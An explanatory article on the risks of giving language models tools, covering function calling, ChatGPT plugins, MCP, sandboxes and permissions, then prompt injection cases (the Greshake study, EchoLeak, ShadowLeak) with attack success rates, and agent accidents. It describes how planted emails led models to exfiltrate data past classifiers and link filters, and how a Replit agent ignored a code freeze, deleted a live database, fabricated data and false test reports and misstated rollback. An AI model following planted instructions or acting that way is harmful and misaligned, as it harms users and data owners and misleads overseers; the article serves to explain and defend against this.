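# Risks of giving language models tools, and whether the model or the people who connect it cause the harm

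## How language models act through tools, and what a sandbox does

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies train these models and sell access to them. Since 2023, they and their customers have connected the models to other software, such as web browsers, email accounts, code interpreters, company databases and cloud servers. Engineers call each connection a tool. A model with tools can book a restaurant table or repair a program, but it can also delete the wrong file or send a request to a stranger's computer. After several accidents of this kind, engineers, companies and commentators have disagreed about whether the fault lay with the model or with the people who connected it.

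When OpenAI announced its first tools for ChatGPT, it wrote that a language model on its own can only "emit text". The text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out. That process is ordinary software that a person wrote and configured, which developers call the harness. It supplies the model's prompt (the text the model works from), carries out the actions the model requests, and sets limits on them.

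### From text to action

Suppose an online shop wants a model to answer its customers and refund lost orders. OpenAI's current guide for developers divides the exchange into five steps.

First, the harness sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools. Each entry on the list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes, such as an order number and an amount for the refund tool. OpenAI inserts these entries into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start of the conversation, in a syntax it has trained the model on. The model therefore receives the tools as text, and OpenAI bills for them like any other text. Second, the model responds with either a sentence for the customer or a tool call, which consists of the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. Third, if the response is a tool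 call, the harness reads it and runs the matching code. Fourth, the harness sends the result back to the model under the same identifier, along with the earlier conversation. Fifth, the model writes either its answer to the customer or another tool call, in which case the process repeats from the third step.

Only the third step affects the shop's money, and it runs on the developer's side. OpenAI's sample code checks the name in the call against a short list of functions that the developer has written. One name runs a weather lookup, another sends an email, and any name not on the list produces an error. A call can therefore send an email only because a developer wrote code for it. *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, an Aalto University course text, adds a step in which the application validates the request before executing it. The mechanism doesn't require this check, and a harness that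 executes every call without it will work just as well when nothing is wrong with the calls.

Roughly, the developer decides which tools exist, whose account they act under and which calls run without a pause, while the model decides whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. Developers can shift this division. OpenAI lets them force a particular call, forbid calls or restrict the model to a subset of the listed tools, and it advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, for example, the code should give the refund function the order number, so that the model cannot name the wrong one. OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which guarantees that the arguments fit the schema but not that they are correct, so a call that refunds 5,000 euros to the wrong person could still pass.

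Developers call the system an agent when the loop runs for many rounds and the model chooses each step based on the last result. In longer runs, later calls build on any early mistake, and the person who set the task may see nothing until the end. The results also bring outside text into the model's prompt, sometimes including text that an attacker planted to look like an instruction (prompt injection).

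### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins, its first general set of tools, on 23 March 2023 (Willison, 2023, *4 posts tagged “chatgpt-plugins”*). Twelve outside developers supplied the first plugins, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, which itself links to many other applications. OpenAI hosted two more, a web browser and a code interpreter. It first gave access to a small group of users and developers from a waiting list.

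A developer who wanted to connect a service wrote a manifest file. OpenAI's example, for a to-do list manager, is about ten lines long. It contains a name and description for the human user, a separate name and description for the model, the address of a formal specification of the service's functions, and an authentication entry set to "none". Users saw the first description when they chose their plugins, and the second went into the prompt. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, OpenAI put a compact description of the plugin into a message hidden from end users, and the model could then choose to call the service if a question seemed relevant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* describes a user who asks where to stay in Paris for a few nights. The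 model calls the hotel-booking service and turns the data it returns into a readable answer.

Programs on the web mostly use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit things such as forms or orders. OpenAI limited its own browser plugin to GET requests, so it could read pages but not submit forms, and ran it in a service separate from the rest of its infrastructure. OpenAI said the restriction reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. Some risk remains because the address in a GET request can carry text to whoever runs the server. For third-party plugins, according to the documentation in the forum thread, OpenAI allowed POST requests but required developers to build a step in which the user confirmed them.

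Code Interpreter was more restricted. It gave the model a session in the programming language Python, behind a firewall and with no internet access. The session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so later code could build on earlier code. OpenAI gave each session temporary disk space and capped its computing resources. Users could upload a file, have the model write code to analyse or convert it, and download the result.

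In the announcement, OpenAI said proper sandboxing was the "primary consideration" when connecting a model to a programming language interpreter, so that AI-generated code would not have unintended effects in the real world. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to contain the effects of the code that runs in it. A hotel-booking plugin offers a fixed set of functions, and a developer can check each one for safety. But a Python interpreter runs any program the model writes, and nobody can review all those programs in advance, so the limits have to come from the environment where they run. OpenAI conceded that cutting off the interpreter's internet access made the tool less useful, but called this the right initial trade-off.

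Before the launch, OpenAI had staff and outside collaborators attack the system, which is known as red-teaming. They found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information that users sent to them. The announcement lists these outcomes without success rates or test conditions, so it is evidence that they were possible, but not of how often they would happen. The email example shows how connecting a model to tools contributes to the danger. A model can write a fraudulent message without tools, but it can't send the message to a victim until somebody gives it access to email. OpenAI also warned that plugins might raise the risk of harm from "mistaken or misaligned actions" by the model in new domains. The March 2023 announcement therefore covered both sides of the later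 dispute over whether the model or the people who connect it cause the harm.

### What replaced plugins

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon conceded that the plugins had not found a market, as Willison noted in June 2023. OpenAI retired them in spring 2024, according to MIT Sloan, but the method behind them stayed in use.

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI made tool calls available to any developer who used its models through the programming interface. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) explains that the company had fine-tuned two models to detect when a function was needed and to write the call in a fixed format. The post also mentions a published exploit in which untrusted data from a tool's output made a model perform unintended actions. It recommends that developers take information only from trusted tools and ask the user to confirm before an application sends an email,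 posts online or makes a purchase. OpenAI had required a confirmation step before POST requests for plugins, but developers using function calling could choose whether to build one.

Every new data source still needed its own custom code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A company exposes its data or functions through a server that follows the protocol, and any AI application with an MCP client can then connect to it. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub and the Postgres database, among others. It later gave the project to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI back the foundation. When they released the version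 of 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. In that version, a tool call is a short message containing the method, the tool's name and its arguments. The maintainers' example calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters".

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most safety decisions to whoever builds with it. Its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. It also says that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. The US National Security Agency reviewed the protocol in May 2026. Its report, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), quotes the project's admission that it cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol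 level. The agency found that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does without a new approval. The July version of the protocol tightened some of this. For instance, it binds a client's credentials to the authority that issued them, and it gives servers a standard way to pause a call and ask the user a question. A product head at the database company Supabase welcomed the second feature because it lets a tool check with the user before a query deletes data. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* nevertheless judges that the overhaul moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

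Code Interpreter ran on OpenAI's servers, in a session that held only what the user had uploaded. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run on the programmer's own computer, which also holds the programmer's files, saved passwords and access keys. As of mid-2026, these products have different default settings.

Codex's default settings are fairly close to the 2023 arrangement. According to OpenAI, it runs without network access by default, and on a local machine the operating system enforces a sandbox that usually confines it to the current project folder. A separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. The user can loosen both. The configuration that OpenAI calls full access sets the sandbox to "danger-full-access" and approvals to "never". Approval requests go to the user by default, but the user can have a second AI agent review eligible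 ones instead. OpenAI restricts its own use of Codex more than the product requires. Its published configuration allows only the two sandboxed modes, and its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

By default, Claude Code relies on permission prompts to limit what commands can do. Anthropic says in its documentation that a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can write anywhere the user's account can if the user approves it. Commands that fetch web content, it adds, are not approved automatically by default. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which the user has to turn on. Commands can then write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. According to Anthropic, the first attempt to reach a new network domain triggers a request for approval or, in an automatic mode,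 a review by a classifier.

Codex still starts with the network off, as Code Interpreter did, but users now have more control over the limits. In 2023 OpenAI set them on its own servers and a Code Interpreter user could not switch them off, whereas a user of a coding agent can remove most of them with a line in a settings file. Users have a legitimate reason to do so, because a programmer who must approve every command stops reading the commands. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and gives it as the reason for building its sandbox. Inside fixed boundaries the agent can work without asking, and the programmer is more likely to pay attention to the few requests that remain.

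### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox restricts what a running program can reach. The operating system, or a container (a sealed-off compartment with its own view of the files and the network), blocks any request outside set boundaries, whatever the program is trying to do. OpenAI's Code Interpreter used containers. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a system that starts a separate container when a conversation needs one. Willison points out in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* that OpenAI's reward scheme for security researchers treats running code inside the sandbox as an intended feature and excludes it from rewards, so a researcher has to show code running outside the sandbox.

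Anthropic's sandbox has two boundaries, one around files and one around the network, and neither is enough alone. A program that can read every file and reach the internet can send a private key to a stranger. A program that has no network access but can write to any file might alter a startup script, which later runs without restrictions. With both boundaries in place, a mistaken or hostile command can damage only what is inside the sandbox, though that may still be a lot. If the project folder is writable, the agent can delete a week of work there that isn't saved elsewhere, without breaking any rule.

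The larger gap is that a sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of access that people grant on purpose. Suppose the shop's developer runs the refund agent in a sandbox that works as intended. To issue refunds, the agent needs a network route to the payment company's system and a credential, which is a key or token that lets whoever holds it act on that system. The developer supplies both. The agent can then send a refund of 5,000 euros to the wrong person without escaping the sandbox, because the sandbox allows the program to contact that address. The money moves on the payment company's computers, which the sandbox doesn't control.

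The scope of the credential, meaning the set of actions it allows, limits the damage in that case. A key might permit refunds of any size on any order, or only refunds up to 50 euros on orders from the last month. Security engineers call their rule for this choice least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. OpenAI applies the rule to its current plugins, a name it has revived for packages that can include MCP servers. In *Security & Privacy*, it tells plugin developers to request only the scopes they need and to verify those scopes on every call. Practice lags behind this advice. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, where users granted blanket access to act on their behalf. Tools could therefore read from private collections of code and write to public ones, so a malicious or compromised tool could publish private code.

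A sandbox may also cover only part of what an agent does. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the shell commands that the agent runs, but Anthropic warns that it does not cover everything in a session. A request to a remote MCP server takes a different path from a shell command, and the server may have wide powers of its own. According to OpenAI's plugin guidance, server-side code has no network restrictions beyond those of its hosting environment. The sandbox may also be missing altogether. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code stop with an error in that case, and recommends it to organisations that depend on sandboxing as a security gate. An organisation that does not turn the setting on could believe that its agent is sandboxed when it is not.

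To understand a set-up described only as "it ran in a sandbox", readers therefore also need to know which folders the model could write to, which network addresses it could reach, which keys were inside the sandbox, and which tools ran outside the sandbox.

### Instructions and permissions

A developer who worries about large refunds can write in the prompt that the model must never refund more than 50 euros, or can have the harness or the payment company reject any refund above that amount. The first is an instruction, and the second is a limit on the model's permissions. If the model writes a call to refund 5,000 euros anyway, the harness executes it when there is only an instruction, whereas with the permission limit the call returns an error and no money is refunded.

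An instruction is more text in the prompt, and it affects the model's output along with everything else there, such as the customer's complaint, earlier results, and perhaps a planted sentence. Training makes models follow instructions most of the time but does not guarantee it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote in March that models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded in a web page or an email. A permission check allows or blocks an action regardless of the model's reasons, which makes it both crude and dependable.

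The maintainers of MCP apply the same distinction to the labels that servers can attach to their tools, such as read-only or destructive. By default, an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. But a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files, and the maintainers state that the labels "aren't enforcement". They write that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data should get it from network controls or sandboxing. They add that no label on a single tool can settle how risky it is, because the risk depends on what else the agent can do. An email search tool that is harmless in one session can be used to steal data in another, where the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages out.

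Approval prompts are a stronger safeguard than an instruction to the model but a weaker one than a sandbox. The harness enforces the pause, but a person decides whether to allow the action, and that person may be tired or may not understand the command on the screen. If they approve the command without reading it, the pause protects about as well as a written instruction would.

Developers need instructions as well as permissions, because permissions are too coarse to block every unwanted action while allowing the wanted ones. An agent that cleans up old files must be able to delete files, and no access rule can specify which ones the user would miss. OpenAI's guidance for plugins combines the two. It suggests wording such as "Do not use to delete records" in a tool's description, and asks developers to validate every input on the server and require human confirmation for irreversible operations.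 OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* lists, among the risks of its developer mode, model errors during write actions that could lose data. The system permits these calls, but the user did not want them. Permissions limit how bad the worst call can be, and the model's reliability affects how often a bad call occurs within those limits. Records of accidents often show both wide access and poor judgement by the agent.

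### Cause, responsibility and prevention

Accident research distinguishes between active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is the act that directly sets off the accident, in this case the call for a 5,000-euro refund. A latent condition is a weakness already in the system that lets an active failure do harm. The unlimited key, the missing confirmation step and the lack of an alarm for large payments are all latent conditions. They can go unnoticed for months because nothing goes wrong until someone or something makes a bad call. The terms describe the order of events and don't assign blame. Either a person or a model can contribute either kind. For example, a person can type a harmful command that works only because a model wrote a careless configuration in an earlier session.

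Investigators commonly identify causes with a counterfactual test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. The shop would have kept its money without the model's mistaken call, and also without the unlimited key, so both count as causes. The test does not rank them. Showing that the accident could not have happened without the unlimited key therefore does not rule out the model as a cause.

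The test has two further weaknesses. First, if the developer had left the model two unlimited keys, either of them enough for the refund, removing one would not have prevented it, so the test would count neither key as a cause. Second, the result depends on what replaces the missing factor. "Without the model" may mean that the shop issues no automatic refunds, uses a more careful model, or has a human clerk work with the same key. If most clerks would have questioned the amount, the comparison counts against the model, but if clerks make the same mistake about as often as the model, it counts against the key. Anyone who claims that an accident would have happened with any tool, or with any user, is making this kind of comparison and needs evidence about the substitute.

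A complete list of an accident's causes does not settle who must explain it, pay for it or change their conduct. That depends on duties, contracts and law, and on what each party knew and could control. For example, Anthropic writes in its documentation that Claude Code has only the permissions the user grants, and that the user is responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. A court may or may not accept that allocation of responsibility, and it does not determine whether a given command was a model error.

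Prevention is a separate matter, because the party who can best prevent another accident may have done nothing wrong. The model's developer could train it to check unusual amounts, which would help every shop a little. The shop could put a limit in its own code, which would prevent this accident there as long as nobody removes the limit. Or the payment company, which didn't cause the accident and owes nothing for it, could start every new key with a low limit, which would also protect shops whose developers never considered the risk.

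## Hidden instructions that turn a model's tools against its user

The shop's refund agent could send 5,000 euros to the wrong person by mistake or because someone tricked it. Suppose the agent checks a courier's web page before deciding on a refund, and a stranger has added an instruction to pay to that page, in text too faint for people to see. If the model follows the instruction, the stranger has used the shop's tool against the shop without accessing its computers. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls it agent hijacking.

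### One stream of text

The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved material all reach the model in a single prompt, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. A developer can label one passage as a web page and another as an instruction, but the model may still follow instructions in the web page. Training the model to ignore those instructions helps only up to a point, because following written instructions is what makes models useful (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

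Prompt injection looks similar to an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. That attack is called SQL injection, after the language of database commands, and Willison coined the term "prompt injection" from it in 2022. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text apart from the command so that the database never runs that text as a command. David C considers the comparison dangerous, because developers who know SQL injection expect an equally complete fix to exist for language models.

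Without tools, a successful injection produces a wrong answer. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the applicant. The recruiter gets a bad recommendation but can still read the CV and reject it. If the model has tools, the harness may carry out the attacker's request before anyone sees an answer. An agent that can read and send email can forward private messages to a stranger, and one that can run commands can delete the user's files. David C tells developers to picture the worst case by imagining that they had given the attacker direct access to the same tools.

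### The 2023 paper

Researchers at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full description of indirect prompt injection, in which the user makes an innocent request but the material the model retrieves contains an attacker's instructions. They compared processing such material to running a stranger's program.

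To test the idea, they built a chat application on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. They gave it mock tools for searching the web, opening addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. These tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. In one test, a planted email made the model read the user's address book and forward the email's instructions to the contacts. If those people used similar assistants, the email could spread like a computer worm. In another test, the model saved part of the planted text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes, when it began following the attacker's text again. Stored memory is still a target. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks that four research teams demonstrated within ten days in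 July 2026.

Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, through a browser sidebar that let the model read whatever page the user had open. They planted text in a page instructing the model to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The model answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. The planted text specified only the goal, and the model worked out the conversation itself. When instructions came from a page, Bing Chat also accepted ones it would have blocked if the user had typed them.

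The paper presents examples rather than success rates, so it shows that these attacks were possible but not how reliable they were. Instructions planted in code comments could influence a programming assistant, but they had much less effect inside larger programs. OpenAI's red team reported similar dangers before plugins launched.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal a company's confidential data by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

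Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could read the employee's emails and any file the employee was allowed to open, but could not send email by itself. Its answers could contain images, however, and the program that displayed an answer fetched them automatically. The requests for these images could carry data out in the address, like the requests of ChatGPT's browser plugin, without the employee clicking on anything.

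The outsider only had to get an email past the spam filter, and needed no account, password or malicious software. The employee then had to ask Copilot about something sensitive during normal work, and Copilot had to retrieve the planted email along with the internal material. The researchers found ways past all three of Microsoft's safeguards: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved addresses from which the display could load content.

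Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft started repairs in the spring and finished them in May on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. The two companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

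Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. That somewhat overstates it, since the theft was a demonstration by researchers and there had been earlier ones. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product that a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. There, too, an email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox, but the user had to click a link to send it out. Willison lists similar leaks in more than a dozen products, going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak was new because the theft did not require a click.

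Copilot stayed within the employee's permissions when it read the files and wrote an answer on the employee's screen. The confidential data leaked because Microsoft had put a stranger's email and the company's files into the same prompt, and because the display could then contact an outside server.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail and the web. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the agent's own servers, so the victim's employer might see no trace of it on its network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August. There is no public evidence of victims in this case either.

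### Three conditions for a leak

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can read private data, take in content an attacker could have written, and communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Removing any one of these three conditions would have stopped EchoLeak. Without access to the company's mail and files, Copilot would have had nothing confidential to send, though the planted email could still have spoiled an answer. If Copilot had ignored messages from outside the company, the attacker's text would never have entered the prompt. If the display had loaded nothing from outside servers, Copilot might still have gathered the confidential material, but only the employee would have seen it.

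Companies usually block the routes by which an assistant can leak data. Amazon, for example, stopped its business assistant Amazon Q from displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. This barely limits the assistant's usefulness, but the model remains as easy to steer as before. Blocking every route is also hard, since any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows a link may leak data. Microsoft's list of approved addresses failed because one approved service could pass data to an outside server. Keeping out untrusted content limits the assistant more. Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, and Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

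Willison is more worried about users who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers, and no supplier sees the whole combination. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server did so because it had the blanket access that the NSA criticised and could also read public comments, which anyone could write.

Theft requires all three conditions, but other kinds of harm do not. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files is dangerous even if it cannot access secrets or send them out.

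### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for part of this problem: a program with extensive permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. For example, a printing service might be able to open every file on a shared computer. If a user who isn't allowed to read the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service does. The usual fix is to have the service check whether the user is allowed to read the file.

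That check is difficult with an agent. The model writes a tool call after reading a prompt that contains several people's words, and nothing in the call reliably shows the harness whose words led to it. David C therefore calls current language models "inherently confusable". He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw the way engineers fixed SQL injection. He concludes that developers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

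He recommends limits enforced by ordinary software. One rule he likes, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A company would not let a random person who emails it use its payment system, so an agent reading that person's email should not be able to use it either. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because a stranger has no right to read the company's files. It would also make an assistant much less useful. The Record reports that someone who made one such proposal conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

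David C sees some value in making attacks harder. Clearly marking outside text makes a model less likely to obey it, and logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. He has less faith in filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He worries that developers will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few had protected.

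### How often attacks succeed

Measurements since early 2026 are much better than the demonstrations of 2023. Some appear in system cards, in which developers report tests of a new model. Others come from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public competitions and uses the attacks from them in its benchmarks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results of one competition together with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Participants had to hijack an agent and hide this from its user. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, counts 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, with at least one attack succeeding against each model.

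The number of attempts matters because a real attacker can try again. A success rate within 15 attempts is the chance that at least one works. VentureBeat reported such figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and later covered the card for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July card for Opus 5, which also gives results for competitors. The newest independent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose latest model reports date from November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's results for prompt injection.

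| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
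| The same, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta), Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
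| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia), Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The best models are improving. Injections succeeded against Opus 4.8 within 15 attempts 5.5 percent of the time on the benchmark where Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But the gap between models is much larger than these gains. On the tracker, injections succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7 percent of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

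The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases. Some of the graphical interface scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, while others gave way after a few. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, an attacker would succeed about 95 percent of the time within 15 attempts and almost always within 200.

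Opus 5 has the most encouraging result so far. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests the problem may be solved in that setting. By the usual statistical rule, however, that result is compatible with failure in about 2 percent of similar scenarios, and new attacks may differ from the tested ones. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, from real-world attack methods and claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so its claim deserves some caution. It also calls its benchmark the only known one to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker gives that model an attack success rate of 2.5 percent.

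These rates apply once an attack reaches the model and do not measure how often attacks do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on two searches of the public web. Google, which examined an archive of two to three billion pages a month, found pranks and harmless requests as well as attempts to steal access keys and delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found instructions for a complete PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. So far, the public evidence of serious harm consists mainly of demonstrations.

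Even a low success rate can be too high for an agent that many strangers can reach. At 0.2 percent per attempt, 10,000 planted messages would produce about 20 successful attacks if they were as effective as the benchmark's and nothing else stopped them. Willison makes a similar point about products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

### The attacker, the model and the integrator

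Nobody intended the shop's mistaken refund, whereas in an injection the attacker intends the harm. That intent matters for blame and punishment, but the attacker was only one of three causes of the Copilot leak. Without the planted email, Copilot would have answered the employee's question and no data would have left the company. The leak would also have failed if the model had ignored the email, or if Microsoft had given Copilot no way to send data out.

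There is no sign in EchoLeak that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. It followed an instruction, as its training had prepared it to do, but the instruction came from the wrong person. This counts as an alignment failure if the model acted against what its developers or users intended although it could have done otherwise. Copilot clearly acted against the employee's wishes, but it is harder to say whether it could have done otherwise. The tracker's results suggest that the choice of model makes a large difference, since attacks in the same test succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against one model and 94.3 percent against another. A successful attack on the second model is therefore due in good part to the model itself.

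If David C is right, though, even the best current model will sometimes obey a stranger's instructions. The company that builds an agent around it knows this, or should, and when it gives the agent access to confidential files, it accepts the risk on behalf of the files' owners. A defender of the company could point out that human assistants may also fall for fraudulent emails, but Gray Swan's figures compare models only with one another, so they cannot show whether a person with the same access would have been safer.

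It is also not always obvious who the integrator is. Microsoft decided what Copilot could read and how its answers appeared, and it fixed the flaw without its customers' help. Customers who had switched Copilot on could hardly have known that an image in an answer might leak company data. But users who connect a mailbox, a browser and a private code repository to an agent have created the dangerous combination themselves, perhaps without realising it. Willison meant his warning for them. How the law divides responsibility between these parties is a separate matter.

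A low failure rate is also less reassuring when there is an attacker. An unlimited key may go unnoticed until the model makes a mistake, but an attacker looks for it and keeps trying until the model makes the bad call. The shop therefore cannot treat one bad call in 500 as rare just because its own customers seldom trigger one. The payment company's system could cap each refund at 50 euros, whether a mistake or an attack caused it.

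## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Agents have also destroyed data when nobody was attacking them. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit emptied a customer's live database. In April 2026 a Cursor agent deleted the database that PocketOS, a small software company, used to run its business. Both owners at first believed the data was gone, but both later got it back. Most public information about the two accidents comes from what the owners and the companies wrote online, often while angry or under pressure.

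### The code freeze at Replit

On Replit's website, people describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it, runs it and puts it online. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent part of July 2025 building an application this way and posted about it on X. The application used a live database of business contacts. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period without changes to the program, and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that emptied the database, which by the agent's count held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

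Lemkin also caught the agent inventing data. He described a set of 4,000 fictional people and said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this. The fabrication, which hid bugs in the application, looks like a separate fault from the deletion, because Lemkin's posts were already complaining about fake data and false test reports before he reported the deletion. Some retellings instead say the agent made these people up to hide the deletion.

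Replit has a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. If that explains the error, the model made a plausible statement about a product it had little information on, and was not concealing anything. But a customer who believed the statement would have given up on data that Replit could restore.

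Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within days Replit began separating test and live databases automatically, and it promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing the code. Before this separation, an agent still developing an application could change the data that the application's users relied on. The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin complained that he had no way to enforce it.

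The model's behaviour and Replit's design both caused the loss. The records would have stayed in place if the agent had obeyed the freeze, or if Replit had already separated the databases so that the same command emptied only a test copy. Replit's design was much easier to change, because the company could separate the databases for its customers, whereas no developer can yet guarantee that a model will obey a freeze.

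### One call to Railway

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the accident, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

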